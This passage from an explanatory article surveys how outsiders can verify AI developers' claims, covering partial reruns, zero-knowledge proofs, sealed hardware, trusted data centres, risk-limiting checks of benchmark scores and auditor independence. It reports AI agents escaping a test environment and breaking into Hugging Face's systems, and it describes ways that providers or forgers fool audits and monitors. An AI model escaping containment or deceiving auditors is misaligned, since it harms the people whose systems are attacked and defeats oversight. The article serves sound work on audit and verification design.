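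Arun and colleagues estimate that repeating one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. An honest provider always wins, even if all the others are dishonest. But if every provider cheats, the referee still accepts one of their results. Customers would have to choose providers who are unlikely to collude or to share a fault, as they might if they rented machines in the same data centre.

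Fixing the order of addition also slows the training. A Llama model with about a billion parameters took 67 per cent longer to train on one type of GPU and 374 per cent longer on an older one with less memory. The software ran on only one GPU at a time and handled only 32-bit numbers, whereas developers train their largest models on thousands of GPUs and often use shorter numbers to save time and memory. Cryptographic proofs of training would remove the need for a second run, but producing them takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the training.

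### Checking a treaty

Several researchers have proposed that countries check each other's compliance with an AI agreement by rerunning parts of training runs. Yonadav Shavit, who worked on proof-of-training-data, set out such a plan in his 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* AI chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they were working on. Inspectors would collect the fingerprints from a sample of chips, and the developer would have to show which training run had produced them. Choi and colleagues note that the paper defined the problem of checking a developer's account of a run but did not solve it.

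*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six largely independent layers of verification. In one of them, inspectors would repeat parts of a declared run on a secure cluster of computers that both sides trust, and power meters in the data centre would show whether the declared work accounted for everything its chips had done.

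A treaty that limits the size of training runs would partly restore the missing margin. A country that secretly trained a model with ten times the permitted computing power would have to falsify most of its account of the run, not just one segment out of 10,000, so a few dozen random checks would probably expose it. A ban on certain training data has no such margin, because a country could break it with a few documents.

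According to Baker and colleagues, nobody has a reliable test for data and code designed to fool partial re-execution. Forgers beat proof-of-learning this way. The trusted clusters and suitable sensors also still have to be built or identified. Baker and colleagues expect that countries could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on these problems.

A larger gap is that inspectors can repeat only the runs they know about. A country could declare one training run truthfully, pass every check on it, and secretly carry out a forbidden run. If the second run used the same data centre, the meters might reveal it. For example, if they showed that the chips did 100 units of work and the declared run accounted for only 80, the country would have to explain the other 20. If the second run used a hidden data centre, inspectors would have no meters to read.

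In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty intended to narrow this gap. It would require countries to move their larger clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities, where rerunning declared work would be one of several checks. Inspectors would still have to find any chips a country had kept back. Baker and colleagues suggest relying on intelligence agencies, interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers. These measures need little new technology, but their success would depend on how many people knew about a secret run and how loyal they were.

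## What can stand in for a rerun that is too costly or too secret?

To repeat part of a frontier model's training, or to check its answers token by token, a verifier needs the weights, the data and suitable hardware. Developers guard the weights because anyone with a copy can run the model, and treat their data and training code as trade secrets. The hardware is expensive. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) quotes estimates of $60 million to $120 million for training a model like Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 16,384 GPUs. Instead of giving the verifier the weights and data, a developer could offer a mathematical proof, a statement signed by a sealed chip, or the verdict of a data centre that both sides trust.

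### Proving a computation without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that the prover did a computation correctly, without revealing the secret numbers in it. For a language model, it can show that the model matching a published commitment gave a particular answer to a particular prompt.

Checking a calculation often takes much less work than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose a prover multiplies tables *A* and *B* and claims that the product is *C*. The verifier picks a random column of numbers *r* and tests whether

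*A* × (*B* × *r*) = *C* × *r*

If each table has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, repeating the multiplication the ordinary way means multiplying a trillion pairs of numbers. The test needs only 300 million, and a wrong *C* is very unlikely to pass it. Zero-knowledge proofs combine shortcuts like this one with commitments:

1. The prover publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. It runs the model, writes each operation as an equation between hidden numbers, and commits to those numbers too.
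3. Random multipliers, which the prover couldn't predict when it made the commitments, combine all the equations into one. If any of the equations is false, the combined one almost certainly is too.
4. The prover sends a short proof that the combined equation holds, and the verifier checks it without seeing the numbers.

The verifier has to trust the mathematics and the checking program, but not the prover or its machines.

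Producing the proof takes much longer than checking it. A 2024 system called zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one pass through Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, while checking the proof took 2.4 seconds, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* reported that the best methods were still thousands of times slower than running the model.

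Proving times are falling fast. Proving a single token from GPT-2 used to take an hour. Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, cut this to under 25 seconds, and *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports 1.5 seconds. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, proved whole answers at 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a newer open-weight model from Google. Spreading the work over several machines raised the speed to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute.

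In August 2026 Attestable, a startup that sells proofs, reported 53 tokens a second for the much larger Gemma 4 31B on a single GPU. That would be a big advance, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that the company had not named its proof system or released anything that outsiders could run. People therefore had to take its results on trust.

Most of these proofs cover a slightly different computation from the one a GPU normally does, because the shortcut above needs exact arithmetic. On a GPU, the two sides of the equation would round differently and fail to match even if *C* were right, so most systems first convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this difference acceptable for checking answers but not for checking training, where the claim is about exactly what the GPUs did.

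Methods that need less computation than a full rerun give up some certainty. In *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to the model's internal calculations and then proves only the parts that the verifier selects. This added less than 1 per cent to the time Llama 2 took to answer. However, the guarantee is statistical, and somebody trustworthy has to set the system up. Like other spot-checks, it suits a customer who wants to deter routine cheating better than one who disputes a single answer.

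### The June 2026 plan for frontier training

Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a system intended to add only 2 to 10 per cent for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

Most of the saving comes from proving only small random samples of the run. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and the model's design. At every step, the GPUs hash some of their intermediate results. A device on the network cables, ideally owned by the auditor, also hashes the traffic between machines. Without that independent record, the developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place.

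The auditor then picks a step. The developer, who is the party under suspicion, reruns it on its own GPUs and proves that randomly chosen numbers in it are correct and match the earlier hashes. The auditor sees only the proof. If 1 per cent of the numbers in a table are wrong and the auditor samples 4,605 numbers, the chance of missing every wrong one is 0.99^4,605, or about 1 in 10^20. If only one number in a million is wrong, a sample of that size will miss it more than 99 per cent of the time.

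The developer could also commit to a limit on the total computing power used. Each proof would include the running total, and the developer could not produce a valid proof once the total passed the limit. That would suit a treaty limiting the size of training runs, but only for declared runs.

Most of this is still only a proposal. The researchers found that making training exactly repeatable slowed it by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight GPUs, but they describe the target values for the full system as "not yet measured". They also know of no zero-knowledge proof of the gradient calculation for a complete language model, even one with a million parameters, in the arithmetic that GPUs use. If such a proof turned out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

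They hope for a working proof of concept within about 36 months and list 13 open problems. One is that hardware faults would corrupt perhaps 100 to 1,000 calculations in an honest run of this size, and a single fault looks the same as tampering. The first version leaves out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training spread over several data centres, so it would not cover many leading models.

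Other work on training is at an early stage too. The same paper describes VeriLoRA, a system that takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of fine-tuning that changes only a small share of a 13-billion-parameter model's weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives computing requirements for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but calculates them by adding up measurements of single operations on artificial data.

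### Sealed hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, whose memory the chip encrypts. The computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter what happens inside. The chip also holds a secret key, which it uses to sign a statement, called an attestation, identifying the software it has loaded.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used enclaves to let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights and without showing the developer the test questions:

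1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement that ties the key to the image.
2. The developer and the auditor check the signature. The developer then encrypts the weights and the auditor encrypts the test code and questions, so that only the enclave can open them.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result.
4. The chip signs a statement containing that result and the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
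5. When customers use the model later, another enclave can attest that the model answering them has the same hash as the one in the log.

This would address a problem that the ARC Prize Foundation had with Claude Fable 5. The foundation withheld its secret tests because Anthropic stored all prompts. But the prototype could handle only small models. The researchers compressed the weights of Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits to save memory, then ran it in an Amazon enclave that had no GPU.

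| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the weights | 4 bits | 4 bits | 16 bits |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Score on MMLU questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the GPU with an ordinary processor outside an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a finished system on GPUs with enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times. The lower score probably comes mostly from the compression and a shorter text limit, but it shows that the signed result applies to the compressed model, not the full one.

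*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for models too large for an enclave. The provider trains or runs the model on ordinary GPUs and records hashes at regular points. An enclave later repeats randomly chosen blocks, each covering a few layers and a few steps, and compares them with the record within a tolerance. The customer learns whether the blocks match but never sees the weights.

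Anyone relying on an attestation has to trust the company that made the chip, because someone who obtained its signing key could forge results. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware so that people can choose which signature to believe. That makes a false result harder to pass off as genuine, but a flaw in any one of the chips could then leak the weights or the questions.

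Researchers have found several kinds of weakness in enclaves. Side channels leak secrets through outward signs of a chip's activity, active attacks interfere with a program as it runs, and memory aliasing gives the chip incorrect information about where data is stored. Makers can fix some of these flaws, and verifiers can stop accepting attestations from vulnerable versions. But according to noze, NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats its H100 enclaves are meant to stop. This gap is serious in a dispute with an AI developer, because the developer may have the chips in its own building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that current AI chips may not withstand attack by a well-resourced government.

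### A data centre that both sides trust

If two governments don't trust each other's chips, they could agree on a place to rerun the work. Scher and Thiergart describe a mutually trusted data centre as one that all parties believe is secure enough not to leak information about what it reruns. The country under inspection would bring in the weights, data and code for randomly chosen parts of a declared run. The data centre would rerun those parts and release only whether the results matched.

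This is the closest of the three substitutes to an ordinary rerun. It needs no new mathematics, and it could work for methods that the June 2026 plan leaves out, provided the developer had recorded everything needed to repeat them. It takes about as much computation as any other partial rerun. But each side has to trust the building, chips, software and staff, even though the other side may have supplied some of them. A hidden transmitter could leak the weights, and a tampered machine could falsely report a match.

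Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order" and list such data centres among the projects that have to start early. They also argue that physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors who can walk through a data centre, count its chips and install cameras don't need chips that can prove their location. But the country has to let foreign inspectors into its buildings, and its consent may be harder to obtain than the technology.

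### Results that carry their own evidence

Sometimes a verifier can check an AI system's result without examining how the system reached it. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) published a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Roughly, the theorem means that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. PSI's research system found the proof on the third day of a run with a non-public Anthropic model, according to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026).

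Outsiders don't have the model or PSI's system, so they can't repeat that run. They don't need to, because PSI published the proof in the language of Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that he believed the proof before he understood it, because Lean had accepted it and human experts had gone over it.

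Lean could have bugs of its own. Only a small part of it, the kernel, has to be right for its verdicts to be reliable, but in August 2026 AI agents helped to expose several faults there. As de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, the response was to let users run a proof through the official kernel and four others, some written in different programming languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to be in all of them. This is the same idea as Wheeler's second compiler. One of the new kernels, con-leche, comes with a mathematical proof of its own soundness. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it, as the kernel's creator recounts in Breitner (2026), *Riemann con leche*.

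The more common problem is that Lean may have checked a different statement from the one people care about. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. In about 38 of the 290 results that came with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI had never claimed that it did. The argument in Lean can also differ from the one in the written paper, as *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found for OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. Such a mismatch doesn't undermine the theorem that Lean checked, but the check doesn't show that the written argument is correct.

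The size of a proof can also make a check less independent, because the verifier may end up borrowing equipment from the prover. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines. When the mathematician behind Xena tried to check it, his computer ran out of memory. He succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores, though anyone can rent a similar one.

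A benchmark score describes what a particular model did under particular conditions, so checking it requires evidence about the run. The score is less informative if it is the best of many runs, whereas a mathematical proof is equally good however many attempts the model needed. Individual answers can sometimes be checked directly. If a developer published the code that its model wrote for SWE-bench Verified, anyone could run the tests and learn whether the code passes, though not whether the model wrote it without help.

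Safety claims are further from having a certificate. "This model will not help anyone carry out a cyberattack" covers every possible prompt, and testers can try only a sample. Lean can also check only exact statements, and there is no agreed definition of "help" that would separate an attacker's request from a defender's. Exact statements can be hard to write even in mathematics. According to Xena, a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of the standard library.

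### Faithful execution of a bad procedure

A perfect cryptographic proof or attestation shows that the prover followed a stated procedure, but not that the procedure was good. A proof would confirm a score that a model earned by memorising the answers, or a training run whose declared data contained a backdoor. The prototype of Attestable Audits is a mild example, because an enclave would sign either its score of 51.4 per cent or the 57.4 per cent it gets when answers that the scoring code couldn't read are left out. The difference implies that the code failed on about one answer in ten.

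An ordinary rerun by outsiders can repeat such faults too, but it lets them investigate by changing the prompt, writing new questions or reading the answers that were marked wrong. Mavrin rebuilt OpenAI's harness that way, and Anthropic found out what had influenced Mythos 5 by restarting it with small changes. A proof of one fixed computation doesn't let an auditor do any of this. The auditor could ask for a new proof for each change, but would depend on the developer to run every experiment.

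Few people can judge the substitutes for a rerun. Anybody can watch a hand count, but checking a zero-knowledge system takes a cryptographer, and checking an enclave takes access to the chipmaker's designs. Mathematicians can face the same problem. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), researcher Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but that his belief is "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied them himself.

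That is tolerable when the two sides in a dispute have their own experts, as rival companies and governments do. Each can write its own checking program, so neither has to trust the other's. Members of the public can only decide which experts to believe. A clear account of the steps helped reassure voters about audits, but the steps of a zero-knowledge proof are much harder to explain.

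## What must be fixed in advance for a rerun to settle an AI dispute?

Between 1999 and 2015, courts in the UK convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices, usually of theft, fraud or false accounting. The main evidence was often a shortfall in the accounts that a computer system called Horizon kept for each branch. Fujitsu supplied and ran Horizon for the Post Office, a state-owned company. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself, and it also controlled access to the records that might have cleared the defendants.

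Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, argued at her trial in 2010 that Horizon could be wrong. Her lawyers asked repeatedly for more of the system's data, and the judge refused to stop the trial when they didn't get it. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant.

There were records that could have been used to check the figures. Fujitsu kept a central archive of every branch's transactions. The Post Office could order extracts, but its contract covered only a limited number each year, and it often prosecuted people without ordering any. Fujitsu's support staff also kept a log of known errors, and there were partial records of when staff had changed a branch's data remotely. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches, could see only recent reports from their own branch.

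Adding up the same accounts again would usually have given the same shortfall. A useful check would have rebuilt a branch's accounts from the archive and compared them with outside records, such as bank records. Nobody could do that without Fujitsu and the Post Office. In 2019 a High Court judge, ruling on a claim by 555 subpostmasters, found that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter a branch's data without the subpostmaster knowing. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament quashed most of the others in 2024.

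A change in the law had made the defendants' position worse. A 1984 Act required prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that rule with effect from 2000, after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, criticised it as impractical. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless somebody produced evidence that it wasn't, and in the Horizon cases that evidence was in Fujitsu's files. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption, but Parliament had not changed it by the start of 2026.

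In 2020, a group of lawyers and computer scientists that included the barrister Paul Marshall proposed a two-stage rule. Anyone relying on a computer record would first disclose the system's known errors and audit reports, and would have to prove the system's reliability only if those raised doubts. Routine cases would end at the first stage, which meets much of the practical objection. The rule works only if somebody has kept the records and the other side has a right to see them.

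### Decisions to make before there is a dispute

American election law settles most of these questions before anyone votes, when neither side knows whether a recount would help it. The last column of the table gives a possible counterpart for a developer's claim about an AI model.

| Decision | In elections | For a claim about an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Which records to keep | Paper ballots, pollbooks and seal numbers, for 22 months after a federal election | Every prompt, answer and tool result; the harness; a hash of the weights; a list of all runs, including the discarded ones |
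| Who reruns | Local officials, while both parties watch | An auditor whom neither the developer nor its critic can choose alone |
| How to select what to check | Officials commit to the machine results, then roll dice | The developer commits to every result, then a public draw selects some |
| How much difference to tolerate | Any amount too small to change the winner | A grading rule and a range for honest repeats, both in writing |
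| How to escalate | More ballots, then a full hand count that replaces the result | More tasks, then all of them, with the new score replacing the old |
| When to stop | When the sample meets the risk limit, or no ballots remain | The same |
| Who pays | The public, or the candidate who asks for the recount | The developer for routine checks; a challenger pays a deposit and gets it back if the claim fails |
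| What to publish | The manifest, the random seed, the totals and the discrepancies | Results for each task, the number of runs and any faults; secret questions once the test retires |

As in a ballot audit, the auditor must choose what to check only after the audited party has made its commitment. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to find scam ads in its public ad library. Meta then ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found, so the regulators saw fewer scam ads than users did.

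A provider can sometimes pass an audit by changing very few answers. Suppose an auditor sends a model 400 applications, half from each of two groups, and the gap between the groups' approval rates is one percentage point above the limit. The provider can pass by changing two answers. In Godinot and colleagues' method, the provider answers a much larger set of questions and commits to all the answers. The auditor then retrieves some of them with a cryptographic method that hides from the provider which ones it is reading. If the set has 4,000 applications, the provider must change at least 20 answers to reduce the gap across the whole set by the same amount. The auditor also includes questions whose true answers it already knows, so each extra change makes the provider more likely to be caught.

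Escalation is harder to copy from elections. A full hand count replaces a wrong result by law, but nobody has comparable power over an AI developer's claim, so a failed check leads to another argument. Developers disagree about how much power an evaluator should have. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the evaluator in OpenAI's proposed federal framework couldn't block a model's release, whereas under Anthropic's plan the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

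Others can continue a check only if developers publish what they need. In July 2026 OpenAI had engineers review suspect tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the coding benchmark that it had recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified five months earlier. The engineers found that about 30 per cent of the public tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. It didn't say which tasks were broken, so outsiders with saved answers can't recalculate scores with those tasks excluded, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with an audit trail that covers how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details its tests require and how its makers limited leaks. The trail should also include a second score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest, according to Ganhotra.

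### A risk-limiting check of a score

The margin argument behind ballot-comparison audits also works for a benchmark score. Suppose a developer claims that its model solved 1,600 of 2,000 tasks, or 80 per cent, and a customer's contract requires at least 75 per cent. The check runs as follows:

1. The developer publishes a hash that commits it to every answer and every grade.
2. A public random draw selects tasks from the 1,600 passes. The auditor can ignore the 400 failures, because a mistake there could only raise the score.
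3. The auditor regrades the saved answers to those tasks, preferably without relying on the developer's scoring code.
4. If every pass in the sample is genuine, the auditor accepts that the score meets the threshold.

The threshold is 1,500 tasks, so the claim fails only if at least 101 of the 1,600 passes are false. That is 6.3 per cent of them. The chance that 46 random draws all miss the false passes is at most

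(1 − 101/1,600)^46 = 0.0498

so 46 clean regrades give a risk limit of 5 per cent. With a threshold of 79 per cent, 21 false passes would be enough to sink the claim, and the auditor needs 227 draws, or 212 if no task can come up twice. If the contract required the full 80 per cent, a single false pass would matter, and the auditor would have to regrade 1,520 of the 1,600.

The auditor also has to decide beforehand what happens if one pass turns out to be false. A plan that draws 74 tasks from the start can allow one false pass and still keep the risk of accepting a bad claim within 5 per cent. If the auditor instead plans for 46, finds one false pass, and then accepts the claim if another 28 are clean, the risk rises to about 7.5 per cent, because a bad claim now has two ways to pass. An honest developer should prefer the larger sample. If 16 of its passes are false, its true score is 79.2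 per cent, which is still above the 75 per cent threshold. A sample of 46 would contain at least one false pass 37 per cent of the time, while a sample of 74 would contain more than one only 17 per cent of the time.

This calculation applies only to regrading saved answers. If the auditor instead ran the model again on the 46 tasks, the model might fail some that it had honestly solved before. A model that solves each of these tasks nine times out of ten would fail about five of the 46. The auditor would need to set a tolerance for such failures based on repeated honest runs.

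Even a perfect regrade establishes only that the model's answers were correct on this test. The regrade would find no problem even if a biased harness had given the model extra attempts, the test questions had been in its training data, or the developer had committed to only the best of many runs. Customers may also be using a different model from the one tested. Each of these possibilities needs its own record, such as the harness code, a list of all runs, or a hash that customers can match to the deployed model.

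### MLPerf's two days on the machine

MLCommons, an AI industry consortium, already decides most of this in advance for MLPerf, its set of speed tests for AI hardware and software. A system has to reach a stated share of a reference model's accuracy, commonly 99 per cent, so it can't win with fast but inaccurate answers. Companies submit their code and logs with their results, and competitors review the submissions before publication.

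The rules also provide for audits in the tests of running trained models. Each round, a random draw selects one submission, and the review committee may choose a second. The committee appoints an auditor with no conflict of interest, who signs a confidentiality agreement and gets two days of access to the company's hardware. The auditor runs an agreed list of tests on the first day and uses the second for further tests that the first day's results suggest. The company has to prove that it followed the rules, so missing records count against it, which is the reverse of what happened to the subpostmasters.

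This auditing method suits MLPerf because the competitors all want the rules enforced and the tests measure something narrow. One or two audits a round can't catch every cheat, but they give each company a reason to keep its records in order, since it doesn't know whether its submission will be audited. Safety claims are broader, and a developer's rivals may share its interest in a lenient standard.

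### How much an auditor needs to see

In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe the only outside investigation. Three researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices. They could examine seven questions agreed beforehand, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They could not query the main model involved, so they could not test any explanation of its behavior by restarting it from a point in the log and changing one thing, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

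More access doesn't help every audit equally. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks. They varied how much access the auditors had to a model's internal calculations, how many queries they could make, and how large the auditing network was, which stood in for computing power.

| Audit task | Models under audit | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and computing power |
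| Detect whether a developer swapped in a false answer | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to internal calculations, especially the early layers |
| Detect lies in a language model's replies | Four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | The first internal layer that the auditor could see; others added little |

For some tasks an auditor could therefore accept less access in exchange for more queries or computing power, so the two sides could negotiate over these terms. The results are a weaker guide to real audits, because the first two tasks used tiny models and artificial data, and training the auditors required the true answers, which a real auditor doesn't have. More access also sometimes didn't improve results on kinds of lie that the auditors hadn't trained on. But the finding on false answers is directly relevant to disputes, because an auditor who suspects the developer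 of tampering has the greatest need to see inside the model.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four assurance levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) so that readers can tell how much an audit proves. At AAL-1, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information and covers the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for leading developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. At AAL-4 the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company, but they don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet.

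By Brundage and colleagues' own account, no audit available today can rule out that the developer deceived the auditor, and people in a dispute usually want to know whether it did. A check on a narrower question can do better. The sample of 46 tasks limits the risk from false passes even if the developer is dishonest, provided that the developer made its commitment first and the auditor grades independently. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, for example after the model changes. Election results don't need an expiry rule because the ballots stay the same afterwards.

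### Auditors that share the model's blind spots

AI developers increasingly use AI models to check other models, which can make a second opinion much less valuable than it looks. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, adapt a method that engineers use for backup systems that fail together. If *n* auditors each miss faults, and the correlation between any two of them is *ρ*, they are worth

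*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent auditors. With a correlation of 0.5, nine auditors are worth 1.8, and no number of them is ever worth more than two. Earlier research that they cite found that nine AI judges from seven model families carried roughly two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Buying models from different companies evidently doesn't remove the problem.

They propose grading every audit from 0 to 3 in three respects:

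- **Control.** The lowest grade is for a party that reviews itself. A separate organisation that the audited company pays gets a 2, and a 3 requires somebody else to appoint and pay the auditor, with access rights that it can enforce.
- **Shared components.** An AI auditor from the same model family, or with the same tools and safeguards, scores low because it may fail on the same inputs. A person who redoes the check shares none of these components.
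- **Evidence.** The model's own account of what it did gets a 0. Logs that the company could alter get a 1. To earn a 2, the company must commit to the logs with an outside witness, and a 3 requires protection against records that were false from the start, such as records made inside sealed hardware.

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. This is a sensible rule for disputes, because a scrupulous auditor can still reach the wrong conclusion from altered logs. It is also harsh, since an audit graded 3, 3 and 1 gets the same overall grade as one graded 1 throughout. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit, with a second AI agent and the provider's logs, would report only 5.9 per cent of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure is an illustration rather than a measurement, because it comes from assumed values, including a 90 per cent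 share of common failures.

A record can have a high evidence grade and still be incomplete. In one set of web pages, 74 readings had stopped at exactly the software's size limit. A hash of such a reading is valid, but it covers only the beginning of the page. One proposed remedy is for each record to state what it covers and what it leaves out. Anthropic's first search for security incidents, which missed a whole batch of transcripts, shows why such a statement matters.

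### What the White House Accord's auditors must check

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, during training and deployment, and ensure that its models don't break into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks these controls, and then an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work. Both report to an independent committee of the company's board.

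The Accord requires the outside auditor to judge the company's controls, but not to confirm a benchmark score, a description of the training data or the company's account of an incident. It also gives the auditor no right to rerun anything. An auditor could still negotiate that right, and it would be hard to do the job well without it, because testing whether a monitor catches dangerous behaviour means running it on examples of dangerous behaviour and counting the misses. But an audit based on policy documents and staff interviews would count the same under the Accord as one that included such tests.

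The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum internal standards for the controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so a company can choose its auditor a month before it sets the standards it will be audited against. The auditors have no deadline to finish, and the commitments are voluntary. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

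Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped to design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and receive a favourable report. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but the criticism is still valid. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly argues that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight.

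On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, an outside firm paid by the developer would get at most a 2 for control. If it worked from the developer's ordinary logs, it would get a 1 for evidence, and so a 1 overall. Developers could raise that score without a new law by hashing their logs as they create them and depositing the hashes with an outside party.

### Secrecy, cost and security

Developers object that auditors would learn trade secrets. The concern is valid even when auditors never see the weights, because Goyal and colleagues note that people can use ordinary query access to extract training data or train a copycat model. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under strict terms. They suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises. Sealed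 hardware might eventually protect this material with less need for trust. Many disputes don't require sensitive access at all, since an auditor regrading 46 saved answers sees only those answers.

Keeping the findings secret is harder to defend. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the Hugging Face investigation, which could cover almost anything at a company that publishes little. A contract could instead list the categories of information the company may remove, such as code and customer data, and guarantee that the auditor can publish its verdict and say how much was removed.

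Cost is a fair objection to repeating a frontier training run, but not to most spot-checks. If an engineer takes an hour to regrade a coding task, the check with the 75 per cent threshold takes about a week, and the one with the 79 per cent threshold takes less than six weeks. Keeping full records costs more and would burden a small developer. Desai warns that smaller firms may be unable to afford an elaborate audit, and wants requirements to match the risk. A rule could also limit how often critics may demand a check, as recount laws do, so that a rival can't use audits to wear a company down. The deposit in the table would discourage frivolous challenges, though it shouldn't be so high that only another AI company could afford it.

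A separate problem is that a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can switch to another after a bad report. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. MLPerf partly avoids the problem by letting a committee choose the auditor.

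The security objection is the strongest of the three. Giving another outsider deep access creates another way for the weights to leak, and a detailed report on a model's safeguards could help somebody defeat them. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board and sometimes to regulators, and publish a shorter version. The public would then have to trust the people who had read the full report. The White House doesn't plan to publish even the framework it will use to test new models, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). There may be good reasons to hide particular test questions, but those reasons don't apply to the sample size, the tolerance or what happens after a failure. Georgia, for example, kept its batch totals secret until the count was over, but everybody knew the rules beforehand.
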